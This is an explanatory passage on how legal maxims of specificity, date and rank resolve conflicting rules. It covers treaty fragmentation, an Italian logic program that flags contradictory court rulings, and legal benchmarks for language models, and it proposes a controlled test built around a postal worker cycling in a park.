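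The Civil Code covers everything the Consumer Sales Act covers. But many rules overlap only in part, like the curfew and the permission to drive to work in Noor's town, so it can be unclear which is more specific.

Suppose two countries share a bay and agree that each may send up to 100 fishing boats into it. Both have also joined a worldwide treaty that limits each member to 50 tuna boats in any one bay. One of the countries sends 80 tuna boats. The bay agreement is more specific about the place and the countries involved, while the treaty is more specific about the fish. Some boats in the bay do not catch tuna, and most tuna boats are elsewhere.

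Counting conditions or the boats covered does not help much in deciding which rule governs. The rule with more conditions is not necessarily narrower, because one condition can exclude more cases than three others together. If the rule covering fewer boats governed, the answer could change whenever the world's tuna fleet grew or shrank.

Conflicts like this are common between treaties, because states negotiate agreements on trade, the environment and human rights separately and for different purposes. The International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006) sets out how lawyers should deal with them, starting from a principle of harmonisation. As far as possible, lawyers should interpret the rules so that a state can comply with all of them. In the bay, the limit of 100 could cover all boats and the limit of 50 only tuna boats. A country could then send 50 tuna boats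 and 50 others, but not 80 tuna boats.

That reading would fail if the bay agreement allowed 100 boats "for any fish, including tuna", and someone would then have to choose which rule governs. The Commission accepts that the more specific rule usually has priority, because it tends to fit the circumstances better and to reflect what the parties wanted. But it says that no general rule determines whether specificity or date matters more, and that this "should be decided contextually".

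The general rule may also prevail, for example if the parties intended it to or if the special rule would frustrate the general rule's purpose. A court would ask whether the two countries meant to depart from the tuna treaty, and whether 80 boats would defeat the treaty's purpose of protecting the fish. Comparing the wording of the two texts would not answer either question. No treaty can override *jus cogens*, the small group of general rules, such as the ban on genocide, that bind every state.

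How someone classifies a case can also determine which rule seems more specific. A dispute over the equipment of an oil tanker might fall under trade law, environmental law or the law of the sea, each with its own principles.

The maxims therefore leave a gap. If the later law prevails only where two laws have the same scope, as Linna and Linna hold, and specificity requires one rule's scope to lie wholly inside the other's, the two maxims divide the cases like this:

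| How the scopes relate | Specificity | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | No answer | The later rule prevails |
| One inside the other | The narrower rule prevails, unless its makers intended otherwise | No answer |
| Partly overlapping | No answer | No answer |

On this strict reading, the maxims did not conflict in *Mancari*, because only specificity applied. The tuna boat case falls in the last row, where only a difference in rank could decide between the rules. Courts can read the maxims more loosely, but then they need another reason to prefer one rule.

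### When both rules still count

A program that picks only one rule can also go wrong, because the other may still matter. According to the International Law Commission, a special rule does not normally extinguish the general one. The general rule still guides how the special rule is interpreted and governs whatever it leaves out. If Sudland's Consumer Sales Act had no rule on who pays to post a broken machine back to the shop, the Civil Code would still govern that question for Ilse.

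Sometimes the special rule determines what the general one means. The Commission cites the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons as an example. A human rights treaty forbids arbitrary killing, and that protection generally continues in wartime, but the Court held that the law of armed conflict determines which killings in war are arbitrary. A program that discarded the human rights rule as too general would lose the prohibition, so it needs to keep that rule and use the law of armed conflict to interpret it.

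Linna and Linna describe the preference for special law as a way of finding the rule made for the situation, rather than resolving contradictions. The Commission treats it as both. On Linna and Linna's view, a program should first look for a special law in every case, even if no rules appear to conflict.

A formal system can represent part of this. Joyce describes a technique called curtailment, in which one rule overrides another without eliminating it. Suppose a shop assistant must answer the phone immediately, but must also serve customers at the till between ten and eleven. Curtailment suspends the duty to answer the phone for that hour, whereas deleting the duty would remove it for the whole day. Curtailment does not capture the wartime example, in which the special rule supplies the meaning of a word in the general one.

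### Is neck pain an illness?

Two maxims can also give opposite answers. Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026) came across such a case in *XAI-LAW* when they translated parts of the Italian Criminal Code, and some court rulings that interpret it, into a logic program.

In 2008 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, classified neck pain as an illness. In 2022 a court in Bari held that it was only pain. The offence of personal injury requires an illness, so someone who shoves another person and causes neck pain may have committed it under the 2008 ruling but not under the 2022 one. The Bari ruling is more recent, but the Court of Cassation is the higher court.

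The program does not choose between them. It contains both classifications and a rule that, in simplified notation, reads:

- contradiction(Condition) if only pain(Condition) and illness(Condition)

When a case involves neck pain, both conditions are true and the program reports a contradiction for a person to resolve. Defeasible logic would reach no conclusion if neither ruling had priority, and Catala would stop with an error. The Italian program reports the conflict as an ordinary result, so it can continue with the rest of the case.

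The maxims tie only if they have equal weight and the one about later law applies to court rulings. Many lawyers would say that a local court cannot displace the highest court's view just by disagreeing later. A program that considered rank first would classify neck pain as an illness. But Dovier and colleagues point out that earlier judgments in Italy are only suggestions and do not become part of the code, so a judge could still follow the Bari court, and a warning leaves the judge free to make that choice.

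The courts may have agreed about the law. If one victim could not turn his head for a month and the other was sore for a day, both rulings might be right. The program cannot detect this because it records "neck pain" but not how serious it was. A lawyer trying to reconcile the rulings, as the International Law Commission recommends for treaties, would start by comparing the facts.

The conflict does not always affect the result. Suppose the shove also broke the victim's skin. The program treats a skin lesion as an illness, so if the attacker meant to cause harm, the offence is personal injury whichever court was right about neck pain. A useful system would run the case both ways and involve a person only if the outcomes differed. Dovier and colleagues already do something similar with vague terms. They have the program try several meanings, and they suggest that a judge can rely more safely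 on a conclusion that holds under all of them.

They also found a ruling that seemed to contradict the code. Under the code, snatching a bag is snatch theft if the force is directed only at the bag, and robbery if there is violence against the person. But a court had convicted someone of snatch theft together with personal injury. The program derived robbery from the facts and reported that this contradicted the verdict.

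A statute outranks a judgment, so the maxim about rank would discard the verdict. That might be a mistake, because the court may have erred, but the programmers may also have misread the statute or missed an exception. Dovier and colleagues use past cases to find such faults, and add exceptions when their rules prove too strict. A program that always favoured its own version of the statute would discard any evidence of errors in that version.

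Larger systems would need far more of this work. Linna and Linna note that a system must jointly check a law's version, its rank in the hierarchy and any special law that displaces it, since each can affect the others. They call defining all those relations a "monumental undertaking". It can even be unclear which law ranks higher, for instance a treaty or a national constitution.

### What existing tests reveal about models

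Several benchmarks include something close to a conflict between valid rules, but each supplies part of the answer or leaves out one of the maxims. ArgGYM, the benchmark of conflicting arguments, either provides the priorities or asks the model to add priorities that produce a given result. SafePyramid's chatbot policies state which rule overrides which. The old and new Chinese statutes in TALD-Bench differ mainly in date. None of them tests whether a model would prefer an old specific statute to a new general one.

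Broad legal examinations do not show that models can resolve conflicts between rules either. *LexGenius* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) includes this ability in its definition of legal intelligence. Its 8,385 multiple-choice questions on Chinese law are based on examinations and recent cases. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the twelve models tested, averaged about 65%, and six legal professionals averaged 88%. The gap was widest in legal application, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 46% and the professionals 89%.

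Liu and colleagues report scores for seven broad areas, such as legal reasoning and judicial practice, but no separate score for conflicts between rules. A model could fail every question about conflicting rules and still score well in an area that contained only a few of them. Most of the models were also small, and all are now old. Even DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025.

Liu and colleagues asked every question in the benchmark in two ways, once plainly and once with an instruction to reason step by step. The average score changed by less than one percentage point for eleven of the models. GPT-4.1 nano's average rose from 48% to 53%, and its score on legal application rose from 31% to 40%.

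The models' average scores could stay the same even if many of their answers changed. If a new prompt corrects 400 wrong answers and makes 400 correct answers wrong, the average is unchanged, but 800 people would have received different advice. To measure this, researchers would have to compare a model's answers to the same question under each wording.

The way researchers run a test can affect scores more than the instruction does. Qwen3-8B scored 56% in the main test but only 28% as the starting point in a separate comparison of training methods, while Qwen2.5-7B scored about the same in both. Because only some of the models dropped that much, the cause was probably the set-up, such as how the scoring program read their answers, rather than their knowledge of law.

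*Mancari* itself would make a poor test question, because a model may simply remember who won such a famous case.

### Testing each maxim separately

A better test would use invented laws and change one feature at a time. Suppose Tom, a postal worker, cycles through Elm Park on his round. One rule forbids cycling in parks and another allows it. Researchers could vary three things independently:

- **Scope:** the ban is narrower, the permission is narrower, both have the same scope, or they partly overlap.
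- **Date:** the ban is later, the permission is later, or both took effect on the same day.
- **Rank:** the ban comes from a higher authority, the permission does, or both come from the same one.

That gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 versions of the story. These are some of them, all with the ban "Nobody may cycle in a park":

| Permission | Later rule | Higher rule | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "People may cycle in Elm Park" | Neither | Neither | Tom may cycle |
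| "People may cycle in parks" | Permission | Neither | Tom may cycle |
| "People may cycle in parks" | Neither | Ban | Tom may not |
| "People may cycle in Elm Park" | Ban | Neither | Tom may cycle, following *Mancari* |
| "People may cycle in Elm Park" | Permission | Ban | Tom may not, unless the higher law allows local exceptions |
| "Postal workers may cycle anywhere on their rounds" | Neither | Neither | Open |

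Varying the features independently matters because they often occur together in real law. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions about conflicts between a general and a specific rule, and the specific rule is also the later one in 80 of them. A model that always chose the later rule would score 80% without considering specificity. If the specific rule were earlier in half the questions, the same model would score 50%.

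The versions also come in pairs, with the roles of the ban and the permission swapped. So a model that always chose the ban because it seemed safer would be wrong in about half of the versions with a definite answer.

Legal experts would have to set the answers independently. They should come from the legal system named in the question, since the maxims vary in strength between systems. If the experts disagreed about a version, or agreed that the law did not settle it, the correct answer would be "open". In the last row of the table, for example, some lawyers might treat the permission as an obvious exception for people doing their jobs, while others might want evidence that its makers had thought about parks.

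Researchers could run every version twice, once with an instruction on how to rank the maxims and once without. The runs with the instruction would show whether the model can follow a given method, and the runs without it would show which method the model uses by default. Rewording each question and reversing the order of the two rules would show whether that default is stable.

A further set should test the condition in *Mancari*. One item could add a sentence to the fourth row, where the general ban is later: "This law ends all earlier permissions to cycle in parks." Tom would then no longer be allowed to cycle, although the scope, date and rank of both rules would be the same. A weaker hint, such as a legislator's speech complaining about bicycles in Elm Park, should make the experts less certain without necessarily changing their answer.

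The open questions need a separate score because a model that called every conflict open would get all those questions right without telling Tom whether he could cycle through the park.
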